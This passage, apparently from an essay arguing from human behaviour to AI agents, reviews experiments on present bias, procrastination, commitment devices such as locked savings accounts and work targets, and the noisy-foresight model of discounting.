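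A later online experiment suggests that people are more aware of their present bias. It lasted three days, and the main analysis used 80 of the 115 people who completed it. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do that day and on the following days, for a few pence each, and predicted some of their later choices. All the pay arrived on the third evening, so it was immediate for decisions made on the third day and delayed for earlier ones. This let the researchers estimate present bias over work and over money separately.

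Participants assigned 4.17 (14 per cent) more tasks to future days than to the present, and their predictions implied a difference of 3.09. For work, β was estimated at between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the statistical model, and the β participants believed they had was estimated at between 0.80 and 0.88. There was no significant bias for money. About three-quarters of the participants correctly predicted whether they would be biased towards or away from the present.

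| | Actual β | Believed β |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | about 0.96 or higher |
| Three-day experiment, work only | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

On these figures, people in the three-day experiment foresaw around 60 per cent of their bias, but the sample was small. Actual and believed β did not differ significantly, so people could have foreseen all of their bias. In the models that treated work and money separately, believed β did not differ significantly from 1 either, so people could also have foreseen none of it. The comparison of predicted tasks is better evidence of some foresight, because the difference of 3.09 was significantly above zero.

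The most obvious reason for the disagreement is how far ahead people had to predict. People can predict what they will choose tomorrow more easily than what they will choose in a week, especially if they did the same job this afternoon.

Differences in statistical method seem less likely to explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little self-awareness. They always paid participants after the last day of work, so they had to assume the same β for work and money. The three-day study also reports estimates under that assumption, with actual β at 0.71 and believed β at 0.74. The assumption made people look more self-aware, so it doesn't explain Augenblick and Rabin's result. They also reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice, which should likewise have brought choices and predictions closer together if people like to appear consistent.

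People seem to expect present bias in others but not in themselves. In a similar experiment, the economist Anastassia Fedyk asked participants to predict other people's choices as well as their own. Actual β was between 0.82 and 0.86. Participants predicted their own choices as if they would have no present bias, but their predictions for other people implied a β of 0.87, close to the actual value. Not knowing that people put off unpleasant work therefore can't explain why participants mispredicted their own choices.

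### People who stick to their plans, or finish early

Many of the people behind these averages show no present bias. In the Berkeley experiment, 29 per cent of the students chose to do more work when the day came than they had chosen in advance, and about a third of people in the three-day experiment did the same. Some of these results are probably statistical noise, because each person's β is estimated from a few dozen choices. But noise would also push some unbiased people's estimates below 1, so the figure of 56 per cent of Berkeley students classed as present-biased over work may be too high as well.

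Many experiments infer time inconsistency from preference reversals between choices that people make on a single day. These reversals don't show whether people will change their minds when the later date comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested this more directly by asking people again at the later date, and at least half of them were time consistent.

Such repeated questions can also separate present bias from changes in a person's life. Someone who reverses a choice may be short of cash that week, and would have chosen differently even without present bias. Only about half of Halevy's participants made the same choice between "now" and "a week from now" every time he asked. However, he used money, so the low rate of inconsistency is less surprising than it would be for work or food.

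The most awkward result for the theory comes from an experiment in which 82 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada had to do about twenty chores, all on one day. The chores were the same kind of Greek transcription as in the Berkeley experiment, and each day the students chose between "today" and "not today". The researchers wanted to find out whether procrastinators see their procrastination coming, but they found very few procrastinators. In the part of the sample least affected by early finishers dropping out of later choices, students chose "today" in 78 per cent of decisions between two dates. They chose it about half the time even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. Fitting the β–δ model to these choices gives a β of 1.54, as though students gave more weight to later discomfort than to present discomfort.

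Of the 82 students, 50 were time consistent in every test, and 29 of those always worked on the first possible day. The researchers think people may simply like to get a task started. In the Berkeley experiment, a student could satisfy that wish by doing a few tasks and leaving the rest, but in the Canadian one, a student who started also had to finish. Dread of the coming work is another possible motive, but the standard model of dread implies that the Berkeley students should also have moved work earlier, and they postponed it instead. Forgetfulness is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because everyone received daily reminders and had to log in every day.

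Like the Canadian experiment, the models of procrastination described earlier mostly concern jobs done in one go, such as sending Akerlof's package or writing a report. People hurried in that experiment, which resembles the models most closely, while the evidence for delay comes largely from experiments in which people could split the work. A batch of chores that takes about twenty-five minutes may be too small to put anyone off, and students who sign up for a four-day experiment may be unusually organised. But β alone doesn't predict when people will delay an unpleasant job, because their wish to get it over with can be stronger than their present bias.

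### When does a change of plan show inconsistency?

A person who regularly drops their plans may still be time consistent. Suppose a man has to decide on Sunday whether to spend Thursday evening on his tax return or at the pub. In an ordinary week, the pub is worth 1 unit more to him. In one week out of ten, a letter arrives on Wednesday that makes the tax return urgent and worth 20 units more than the pub. On Sunday he doesn't know whether the letter will come, so the expected advantage of the tax return is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and he chooses the tax return. If he can choose again on Thursday, he will go to the pub nine weeks out of ten. An observer would see him repeatedly abandon a sensible plan for an immediate pleasure, but he has no present bias and changes his mind only because he has learned that no letter came.

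Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove how far this problem extends when people learn something between the first choice and the second and have single-peaked preferences. Such people have a favourite amount of work, for example, and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Their observed choices rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. If the man ever prefers the tax return on Thursday, a rare but important piece of news could explain all the evenings at the pub. Complete reversals are rare in real data, so most experiments in which people revise their choices can't establish inconsistency without further assumptions.

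The problem affects estimates of β as well. In an appendix, Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to divide work equally between two dates and revises the split on the first. They show that

(γ − 1) × m = average of log(expected cost of later work / cost of work now) + log β

where γ is again the power in the cost of effort and m is the average logarithm of the ratio of sooner work to later work after the revision. The costs are what the person knows about them by then. An economist who ignores the first term on the right will attribute any effect of news to β.

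That effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose working now always costs 1, but on the first date the person learns whether working next week will cost 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. With γ = 2, they do a third of the work now if next week's cost is low and three-fifths if it is high. On average they do 47 per cent of it now, although they had planned to do half. An economist who overlooked the news would estimate a β of 0.87, close to the usual estimates for work, for a person whose β is actually 1.

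News can also lead the economist to overestimate β. This happens when the person learns about today's costs but nothing new about next week's, because they then do more than half of the work now on average. People probably do learn more about today's costs, since they find out on the day that they have a headache or a free afternoon. So news may make people in these experiments look less present-biased than they are, at least if their expectations are right on average. But if they habitually underestimate how busy next week will be, they will cut back their plans even without present bias. Augenblick and colleagues reply that alternative explanations of this sort don't account for why the students who cut back most tended to prefer being bound to their original plans.

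The other remedy is to ask people to put a monetary value on the options, which Strack and Taubinsky show lets economists identify time inconsistency. Unlike a choice, a price shows how strongly the man prefers an option, so a rare but important week gets its proper weight. Suppose one unit is worth £1 to him, and he will make any payment at some later date. On Sunday he would pay £1.10 to do the tax return rather than go to the pub. On Thursday he would pay £20 to do it in an urgent week, and £1 to avoid it in an ordinary week. His average Thursday price for doing the tax return is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, which is also £1.10. News changes his price from week to week, but if he is time consistent and his expectations are correct, his average Thursday price must equal his Sunday price.

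Present bias does change his average price. Suppose doing the tax return on Thursday evening involves 4 units of tedium, and its benefits come later, worth 3 in an ordinary week and 24 in an urgent one. With β = 0.7, the immediate tedium is equivalent to 4/0.7, or about 5.71, in money he will pay later. His average price on Thursday is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 24 − 5.71, or about −£0.61. On Sunday it was £1.10, and the news he receives between the two days can't explain the fall.

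Experiments that offer wages collect roughly this kind of information, because people reveal how much money they require for each extra task. The estimates from Augenblick and Rabin and from the three-day experiment are therefore better protected than those from experiments in which people only trade tasks between dates. The protection is incomplete because it depends on money being equally valuable on both occasions and on people having realistic expectations.

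### How much this leaves of the first two premises

The argument from people to AI agents began with the premises that people often foresee the distant harms of their choices and give those harms little weight. The experiments with work provide limited support for the first premise. Participants had practised the tasks and knew how many they would have to do on each date, so miscounting the tasks or not knowing what they involved can't explain why they put work off. But because of projection bias, they still misjudged how the work would feel. The later date was also usually only days or weeks away, so the experiments don't test whether the woman without a pension can foresee being sixty-five.

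The phrase "little weight" in the second premise is too strong. The average person seems to give a later chore roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the weight they would give the same chore today, and may discount non-monetary rewards more. Many people show no such bias, or show the opposite bias on some tasks. People with present bias foresee part of it at best, and they predict it better in others than in themselves.

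The third step, that foresight and motivation can separate, requires only one person who correctly foresees a cost but gives it less weight because it comes later. Experiments can't easily identify such a person, because estimates of one person's β are noisy and that person may have changed their choice because of private news. Group averages are more informative, since an average β can't be below 1 unless some people's β is below 1. The average in the wage experiments is around 0.8, which private news alone is unlikely to explain, so there are probably many such people.

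## What do commitment devices show?

People who foresee a cost but give it less weight because it comes later are hard to identify in experiments, but they sometimes reveal themselves by paying to restrict their later choices. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. A simple example is going shopping with a fixed amount of cash and no cards.

The choice between exercise and a nap shows why economists take this behaviour seriously. With β = 0.7, a woman values the next morning's exercise at 1.4 in the evening but at −1 in the morning, so she will stay in bed. If she signs a contract in the evening that sets an immediate penalty of slightly more than 1 unit for staying in bed, she will get up. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.4 units that evening to sign it.

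A woman with no present bias would exercise without the contract, and a woman unaware of her present bias expects that she would, so neither wants it. The only person who should pay for it is someone who foresees that exercise will do her good and recognises that this foresight won't motivate her enough to do it.

### Deadlines, locked accounts and harsher pay

The best-known experiments on commitment concern deadlines. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) let 51 MBA students set binding deadlines for their own class assignments, and 37 did. In another study, they paid students 10 cents for each error they found in three dull texts, and deducted $1 for each day a text was late. Some students had evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own, and some had only a final date three weeks away. Students who chose their own deadlines did somewhat better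 than those with only a final date, but those with evenly spaced deadlines did best.

The finding that people want deadlines has replicated better than the finding that deadlines help them. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants and twice the pay. For each text, about nine in ten of those who could set their own deadline did so. But the three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or money earned, and even the group with evenly spaced deadlines handed in only 52 per cent of its texts. The original authors no longer had their instructions, so the two studies may differ in ways that matter. But Hyndman and Bisin also describe an experiment in which deadlines did not help. It paid students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks, and over 60 per cent succeeded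 without weekly deadlines, compared with about 40 per cent with them.

Savings accounts test commitment with more at stake. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in the lock. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one, and most of them also bought a savings box to which only the bank had a key.

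After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined it, than in a control group. This difference was equal to 81 per cent of what clients had held before. The estimate is imprecise, and the gain was not clearly larger than among clients whom the bank had only visited to encourage saving. The evidence is firmer for the proportion of clients who increased their savings, which was 10 percentage points higher than in the control group and about 6 points higher than among those who received only encouragement.

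Ashraf and colleagues had earlier asked clients to choose between hypothetical payments at different dates. Women who were more patient about distant dates than near ones were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts, but for men the link was small and not significant. A locked account can also keep money away from a spouse or a cousin, a use unrelated to present bias.

That objection is weaker when people commit to giving something up. The same bank offered smokers an account that paid no interest and returned their deposits after six months only if a urine test found no trace of nicotine. Otherwise the money went to charity. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) report that 83 of 781 smokers (11 per cent) signed up. By the end, those who signed up had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on six months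 of cigarettes.

In a surprise test after a year, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't. About 9 to 15 per cent of the comparison group passed, depending on how one counts people who refused the test or couldn't be found. By then the bank had returned or given away all the deposits, so nobody stood to lose money by failing. Other smokers received pocket-sized pictures of diseased lungs and similar harms, which had no detectable effect. Böhm-Bawerk suggested that people need a more vivid idea of the future, so one might expect the pictures to have helped, although fewer than half of the people interviewed a year later remembered them and knew where they were.

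The most persuasive evidence comes from *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015), which followed about a hundred full-time data-entry workers in an Indian office for more than a year. They normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly. On some days they could choose a target, and if they missed it, they earned half that rate for the whole day. A worker who set a target of 5,000 fields and entered 4,900 would get 73.5 rupees instead of 147. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so for the same output, a target could only lower a worker's pay.

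Workers chose a target 36 per cent of the time, or 28 per cent if absences count as refusals. Being offered the option raised average output by 2 per cent, which implies a rise of 6 per cent for those who used it. The firm would have had to raise the pay rate by 18 per cent to get the same increase.

Kaur and colleagues also randomly assigned workers to different paydays. Output was 8 per cent higher at the end of the weekly pay cycle than at the start. Steady discounting could explain this only if workers discounted by about 4 per cent a day, which compounds to more than a million per cent a year. The β–δ form doesn't fit well either, because it predicts a jump on payday itself, whereas output rose through most of the week. A hyperbolic curve fits better. The workers whose output rose most towards payday, and who therefore seemed most impatient, were also 49 per cent more likely to commit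 themselves to targets.

### Who says yes, and why

Take-up was modest in three of these four cases, and most smokers and savers turned the commitment down. Those who did may still have been present-biased. They may have been unaware of their bias, or they may have wanted to keep their options open in case of illness or an urgent bill. Even someone fully aware of their bias should refuse a contract if the risk of an unavoidable penalty outweighs the contract's benefit.

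A more serious problem is that people may accept commitment devices for reasons other than wanting help with self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was chosen by 64 per cent when it required 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12, and 32 per cent when it required 16. On their own, these results would look like strong evidence that people know they need help to exercise.

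But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Someone might conceivably want to be stopped from exercising too much, but the two contracts can't both be remedies for the same weakness.

Random error could produce this pattern. Suppose nobody in a group of 100 has any use for either contract. Seventy of them think it through and refuse both, while thirty effectively toss a coin for each one. About fifteen will accept the contract for more visits, fifteen will accept the one for fewer, and seven or eight will accept both. About half of those who accept one contract will therefore accept the other, compared with about 15 per cent of the whole group. Since everyone should refuse both contracts,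 every mistake adds to take-up and none offsets it.

The coin example oversimplifies how members chose, since Carrera and colleagues rule out that members had simply stopped paying attention or confused the two kinds of contract. More realistically, members tried to work out what a complicated contract was worth to them and sometimes overestimated it.

Social pressure could have a similar effect. People may accept an experimenter's offer because refusing feels awkward, or because signing up for a worthy goal makes a good impression. In the Philippines, marketers visited savers at home and approached smokers in the street. Most of the smokers who signed up also had a bank employee visit regularly to collect deposits. Take-up was 12 per cent among those offered this service and 4 per cent among those who were not, though other differences between the groups may have contributed. Smokers might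 welcome the visits as a commitment in their own right. But according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL, it is still unknown how much of the effect on smoking was due to the money and how much to the visits.

People may also commit themselves without expecting to fail. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, a laboratory study, participants often committed in advance to an option that required more effort or a longer wait but paid more. A model in which they were trying to maximise their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they feared their willpower would fail.

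Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members how often they had gone in the past and told them, truthfully, that people there tended to overestimate their future visits. The researchers estimate that this increased the share of their own present bias that members foresaw from 30 to 49 per cent. It also reduced demand for contracts to go to the gym more often, although demand should have risen if it came from self-knowledge.

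This makes sense if the contract might fail. Suppose a member thinks that the extra exercise would be worth $15 to her and that she is 95 per cent likely to make the 12 visits with $80 at stake. She expects to lose $4, so she signs. Suppose she then learns how optimistic people are and, seeing her own weakness more accurately, lowers her estimate to 70 per cent. She now expects to lose $24, so she refuses.

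The number of people who accept a commitment contract is a poor measure of how many know they are present-biased. It could be too high because some people accept by mistake or out of politeness, or too low because the most self-aware people decline.

The gym experiment also asked members how much they would pay for a bonus for each visit, which is a better measure. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8, the amount she will collect. If she values it at more, she must want the incentive because it will make her go more often. On average, members were willing to pay an extra $1.78 to $3.00 for each additional visit they expected the bonus to produce, and here the information about overestimating increased the amount. Errors in valuing a bonus can go in either direction, so they tend to cancel out in the average, unlike errors about a contract when the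 only possible mistake is to say yes. The bonus valuations are therefore good evidence that people partly foresee their own failure to do what they know is good for them, even if their answers about contracts are not.

The evidence from the Indian office is also fairly robust. Workers averaged 93 per cent on a quiz about the contracts, tried them out beforehand, and then chose repeatedly for months. Confusion should fade with that much practice, yet the link between impatience and choosing targets grew stronger. After two months, workers whose output rose sharply towards payday were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a target, which is hard to explain by noise or a wish to please.

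Present-biased workers should want a target more the evening before than on the morning itself, when the effort is closer, but take-up was about the same. Kaur and colleagues suggest this was because workers didn't yet know in the evening whether the network would be slow or their bus late. On days with little such uncertainty, the expected difference did appear. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than their planned tests.

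### Commitments that fail

A person can know that she needs a commitment and still choose one that is too weak. Suppose the woman who plans to exercise expects her β to be 0.75 in the morning, when it will really be 0.7. Exercise brings 8 units of discomfort and 10 of later health, so she predicts that it will then seem worth −8 + 7.5 = −0.5 and that a fine of 0.6 should be enough. She doesn't want a larger fine in case she wakes up ill. In the morning, exercise seems worth −1, so she pays the 0.6 and goes back to sleep. Her slight misjudgment of her bias has left her worse off than if she had never signed.

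This seems to have happened to many savers in another experiment in the Philippines. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2016) studied 913 people on low incomes, half of whom were offered an account that required regular deposits. Of those offered the account, 27 per cent took it, choosing their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. By the date of their savings goal, about 130 days later on average, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved only 27.

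Of those who opened the account, 55 per cent defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because it would have struck at different points in the plan, and most clients either stopped immediately after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Of all clients, 80 per cent had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John also found that, among people with similar present bias, those more aware of their temptations were less likely to open an account and less likely to default if they did. The people most at risk were aware enough of their temptations to want a commitment but underestimated how strong it needed to be.

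Failure was common in the earlier trials too. Half of the locked accounts that Ashraf and colleagues studied never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and 66 per cent of the smokers who signed up failed the six-month test. Before hearing about the contract, 74 per cent of those who later signed had predicted they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined. The signers were thus more optimistic, which one would not expect if they had signed because they saw their own weakness clearly. Some may have signed because they were confident of getting their money back. But Giné and colleagues point out that those who failed had deposited less, and that even an unsuccessful attempt may make it easier to quit later.

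### How foresight can lengthen motivation

When a commitment works, a person acts for a distant goal even on days when the goal alone wouldn't have motivated them. Suppose the woman without a pension would get 10 units of satisfaction from spending 200 on payday, and 12 units in old age from saving it. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, she prefers to spend on payday, because 10 is more than 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. A month earlier, she prefers to save, because both rewards are in the future and spending is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, while saving is still worth 8.4.

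If she sets up a deduction from her salary that month, her earlier preference determines what happens on payday, even if she can cancel the deduction. Suppose cancelling takes an hour of forms, which is worth −2 units to her. Cancelling and spending the money is then worth 10 − 2 = 8, slightly less than the 8.4 from leaving the deduction alone, so she leaves it. She cares no more about her old age than before, but spending the money now takes immediate effort, which her present bias makes her put off.

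Measuring her motivational horizon by her impulses on payday would therefore make it look shorter than it is. Anyone predicting what she will do over the next thirty years would have to consider whether she can arrange things in advance, and the same is true of an AI agent with a similar bias.

Employers have made commitment devices a standard arrangement. In 2004, the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. They give up nothing on the day they join. Ashraf and colleagues report that people in the plan went from saving 3.5 per cent of their income to 13.6 per cent in 40 months.

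As Giné and colleagues note, employees can leave Save More Tomorrow by filling in a single form, and the plan relies on people's tendency to stick with existing arrangements and their dislike of seeing their pay fall. A naive employee might therefore join as readily as a sophisticated one, and stay in because he keeps putting off a review of his pension. We can learn less from the plan than from the Indian targets about whether people foresee their own weakness. But it suggests that other people's foresight, here that of the plan's designers, can make up for what an employee lacks.

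The rise to 13.6 per cent probably overstates the plan's effect, because the employees who chose to join may have been readier to save than their colleagues. Forty months is also a small part of a working life. An employee who moves to a firm without such a plan, withdraws the money early or borrows more may reach retirement with much less than the contribution rate suggests.

A few signs suggest that gains can last after a commitment ends. The smokers' improvement was still there six months after the contract expired. In the first savings experiment, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and clients left the money in 109 of them. Some of these clients may have forgotten an account with 100 pesos in it. But six others reached a target amount they had set, and all six put their savings into a new locked account, although some could have earned more interest elsewhere.

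Self-binding can help an agent act for a distant outcome only if the agent already cares enough about that outcome when it plans ahead. Someone who discounts steeply at a constant rate never has a more patient plan to protect. An agent that gives no weight to anything after a fixed date has no reason to give up anything for a commitment whose benefits come after that date, however clearly it foresees them.

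## Could present bias be a failure of foresight after all?

A woman who never saves might care fully about her old age but have only a vague idea of what it will be like. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) model this possibility mathematically in *Myopia and Discounting*. The person in their model is perfectly patient, but she chooses as if she discounted the future because she sees distant events less clearly than near ones. Their simplest example is a driver who hits a pothole because it looked small from a distance. Her mistake doesn't show that she cared less about the impact because it was a few seconds away.

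Laibson brought the β–δ form into mainstream economics, and he and Gabaix present the new model as an addition to present bias, not a replacement for it. But if poor foresight of this kind explained most human impatience, the second premise of the argument from people to AI agents would be false, because people would be underestimating distant costs rather than foreseeing them and giving them little weight.

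### Impatience without discounting

Suppose a woman imagines an event t periods away to judge how good it will be. Its true value to her is u, and her impression of that value is right on average but noisy. The noise grows with distance. Its variance is zero for an event happening now, v for an event one period away, and vt for an event t periods away.

She also knows how good such events usually are. Suppose their values average zero, with variance V. Gabaix and Laibson think zero is a natural assumption because good and bad events are both common, and because she has to compare even a pleasant event with whatever else she could be doing.

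She shouldn't take a noisy impression at face value. If a trip next year seems wonderful, she is probably imagining it a little too favourably, so she should move her estimate towards the average trip. When the noise and the values both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs) tells her to multiply her impression by

V / (V + vt) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = v/V.

Her impressions are right on average, so her estimates average u/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic discount function, with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson call it as-if discounting, because an economist who watched her choose would infer that she discounts the future, even though she gives every period full weight.

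With α = 0.1, the noise in her impression of an event ten periods away has the same variance as the events themselves. She therefore relies equally on her impression and on the average of zero, so the event gets half weight. If a period is a year, an old age thirty-five years away seems to matter 22 per cent as much as it will (1/4.5).

The hyperbolic shape comes from assuming that the noise variance grows in proportion to delay. Constant discounting would require it to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. The same formula can produce something like β–δ discounting if all the noise appears as soon as an event is delayed at all and then stays constant. If the variance of that noise were three-sevenths of V, every future event would get a weight of 0.7.

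The woman also changes her mind as a hyperbolic discounter does. Suppose she can have 10 units of satisfaction or, ten periods later, 15. When the rewards are fifty and sixty periods away, they seem worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/7 = 2.14 on average, so she usually plans to wait. When the first reward is available immediately, it seems worth 10 and the later one 7.5, so she usually takes the 10. But she has no reason to bind herself to her original plan, since she made it when she knew less.

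Estimates move towards whatever the person considers normal, which isn't always zero. Suppose the driver would lose 2 by swerving, about 1 by hitting most potholes, and 4 by hitting this one. If the noise has nine times the variance of the losses from potholes, her estimate moves only a tenth of the way from 1 to 4. She expects to lose 1.3 by hitting it, so she carries on, which is the right decision given what she knows. The adjustment can also make distant things look better than they are. If a traveller thinks the average trip is worth 1, and α is again 0.1, a dull trip worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75 from ten periods away.

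Gabaix and Laibson's main prediction is that people who forecast better will look more patient. They cite evidence that people with higher IQ scores discount less and that people who are drunk or distracted discount more. Being told how much a later claim would increase their pensions made older American workers four percentage points more likely to still be working a year later. The workers presumably already cared about their later income but hadn't known how much waiting would add to it.

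When Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden gave monkeys abstract choices on a screen between sooner and later rewards, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted future rewards at 10 per cent a second. The same monkeys discounted very little in a foraging task with the same timing. A real distaste for waiting should have affected both tasks, so the monkeys had probably not understood the first one.

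The human evidence is less clear. Alcohol could weaken self-control as well as foresight, and intelligent people might be better at both. In an experiment on chores by Alex Imas and colleagues, people who had to wait an hour before dividing work between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided immediately. They may have used the hour to form a better idea of the later work, or a temptation may have faded. The delay had little effect on their other decisions, which is some evidence for better foresight.

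### Impatience when nobody has to wait

When people choose between sums of money, much of their apparent present bias seems to be neither impatience nor poor foresight. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave people a task that required the same kind of calculation as discounting but involved no waiting.

The experiment had 500 participants, recruited online. In one part, they chose between a hypothetical later payment, such as $50 in twelve months, and smaller payments that came sooner. The longest delay was seven years. In the other part, the $50 shrank twelve times, by 4 per cent each time, and participants chose between what was left and other amounts. They had a chance of being paid immediately for one of these choices. The correct value of what was left is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, however impatient the participant is.

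Participants undervalued money that shrank a few times and overvalued money that shrank many times. With real delays, their implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for every extra year. In the shrinking task it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, so the hyperbolic pattern was 86 per cent as strong with no delay. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to the shrinking task, they got a β of 0.85. That can only reflect mistakes here, though an economist would normally take it as strong evidence of present bias.

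The same people tended to go wrong in both tasks. For matching questions, such as $40 in six months and $40 shrunk six times, the correlation between their answers was 0.34. This is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to the same question about delayed money when they are asked it twice, several months apart.

In a second experiment, 645 people made hypothetical choices about delayed money and then rated how sure they were that each answer reflected what the payment was worth to them. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their answers. They also answered two of the questions twice, and changed their answer 60 per cent of the time. Their implied annual impatience was 4.5 times as high over one month as over seven years when they were unsure, but only twice as high when they were sure. This decline was a tenth as large among answers that were both confident and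 consistent as among the rest. The results were similar when another 500 people made choices about food-delivery vouchers, each valid for only a week, which some of them really received.

Enke and colleagues also made the choices harder for 302 people by writing amounts or dates as sums, so that $40 became (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12, and limiting each decision to 25 seconds. These participants were less sure, less consistent and more hyperbolic. The time limit always came with the sums, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

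Someone who misjudges the value of $50 shrunk twelve times knows exactly what will happen to the money but has trouble working out the result, so her mistake isn't one of forecasting. Enke and colleagues point out that models like Gabaix and Laibson's, in which the noise comes from the actual passage of time, can't immediately explain such mistakes. In many experiments with money, then, a participant who seems impatient may have foreseen the payment and cared about it, but got the calculation wrong.

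Discounting measured with money can still predict behavior in other settings. Zhang and Ma found that it predicted procrastination on a long task, but only when they tracked the whole course of the work. They found no link when they measured procrastination with a questionnaire or by the date on which people finished. Even a robust link wouldn't show whether present bias is a failure of foresight, because people who are bad at valuing delayed payments may also be bad at planning their work.

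Enke and colleagues think one way of measuring present bias avoids the problem. The experimenter asks a participant to choose between a payment now and one in six months, and then between one in six months and one in twelve. Both choices involve a six-month gap, so the calculation is equally hard. If the participant is more impatient in the first choice, the likely reason is that one payment is immediate. In three experiments with delayed rewards, implied annual impatience was 3 to 4 percentage points higher when one reward was immediate. The difference was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers, or when the experimenters made the choices harder. In the shrinking task, it went the other way. So a small present bias remains even for money.

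The experiments on work mostly use this kind of comparison, so it is just a coincidence that the shrinking task gives a β close to the usual estimates for work. Enke and colleagues suspect that complexity also affects choices about work and consumption, but they didn't test this.

However, keeping the gap constant doesn't remove the noise in Gabaix and Laibson's model, so other evidence is needed to rule out that explanation. The noise grows with an event's distance from the present, so people would see today's chores more clearly than next week's even if the arithmetic were easy.

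### Familiar chores and paying to be bound

Noise has trouble explaining why people put off work they know well, as participants did in the experiments with chores. In the model, experience changes the value towards which people adjust their estimates. Suppose a woman has spent weeks copying Greek letters and knows that an hour of it is worth −8 to her. When she thinks about next Tuesday's hour, she adjusts her impression towards −8 instead of zero. Her average estimate is then

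−8 + (−8 − (−8)) / (1 + αt) = −8

at every delay. However hazy her picture of next Tuesday, she expects the usual tedium. Noise therefore gives her no reason to ask for more work next week than she would do today, but that is what Augenblick and Rabin's practised participants did.

She might still be unsure how tired she will be on Tuesday, but this doesn't make Tuesday's work seem easier on average if she is as likely to be more tired than usual as less tired. Her forecast would explain the results only if she kept expecting an unusually good Tuesday despite many ordinary ones. People may well be optimistic in this way, but that would be a bias that experience has failed to correct, and Gabaix and Laibson's model doesn't include such a bias.

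The model also can't easily explain people who foresee their change of mind. If a patient woman knew that on Tuesday she would want to do fewer chores than she now plans to do that day, she would realise that she was underestimating the chores and change her plan at once. So someone whose only problem is noise can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Participants in the three-day experiment did expect such a change, at least in part.

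For the same reason, nobody in the model pays to restrict their own choices. Gabaix and Laibson count this in the model's favour, noting that few people outside experiments buy commitment for its own sake (personal trainers and website blockers are among the exceptions) and that most experiments find little willingness to pay for it. This is a reasonable point about how many people sign up for commitment, particularly since some of them do so by mistake.

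But noisy foresight doesn't explain why data-entry workers in India kept choosing targets that could only reduce their pay. They knew the work, the rate and the date of payday, so they had little to be unsure about. Present bias explains why the workers who sped up most towards payday were also the keenest on targets, whereas noise wouldn't lead any of them to choose one. Nor does noise explain why many gym members valued a bonus for exercising at more than the money they expected to collect from it.

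### Imagination and the brain

People with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions often lose the ability to imagine detailed events in their own future, as well as much of their memory. If people were impatient mainly because they picture the future badly, those who lose this ability should be extremely impatient. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2015), in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, compared six people who had this kind of amnesia with 20 others. The two groups' choices between immediate and delayed rewards were indistinguishable.

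Cues about specific personal events around the time of a later reward even changed the choices of the amnesic participants, who could not imagine the events in detail. Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes another study in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined how they would spend a reward, but people with amnesia did not.

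A person with amnesia may still have the foresight these choices require. She can know she will need money in five years without being able to picture any day of that year. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, suspected that people could use such general knowledge to answer questions about hypothetical money. So they gave seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people a task with delays that the participants experienced. Participants could look immediately at a photograph partly covered by black lines, or wait up to 25 seconds to see all of it.

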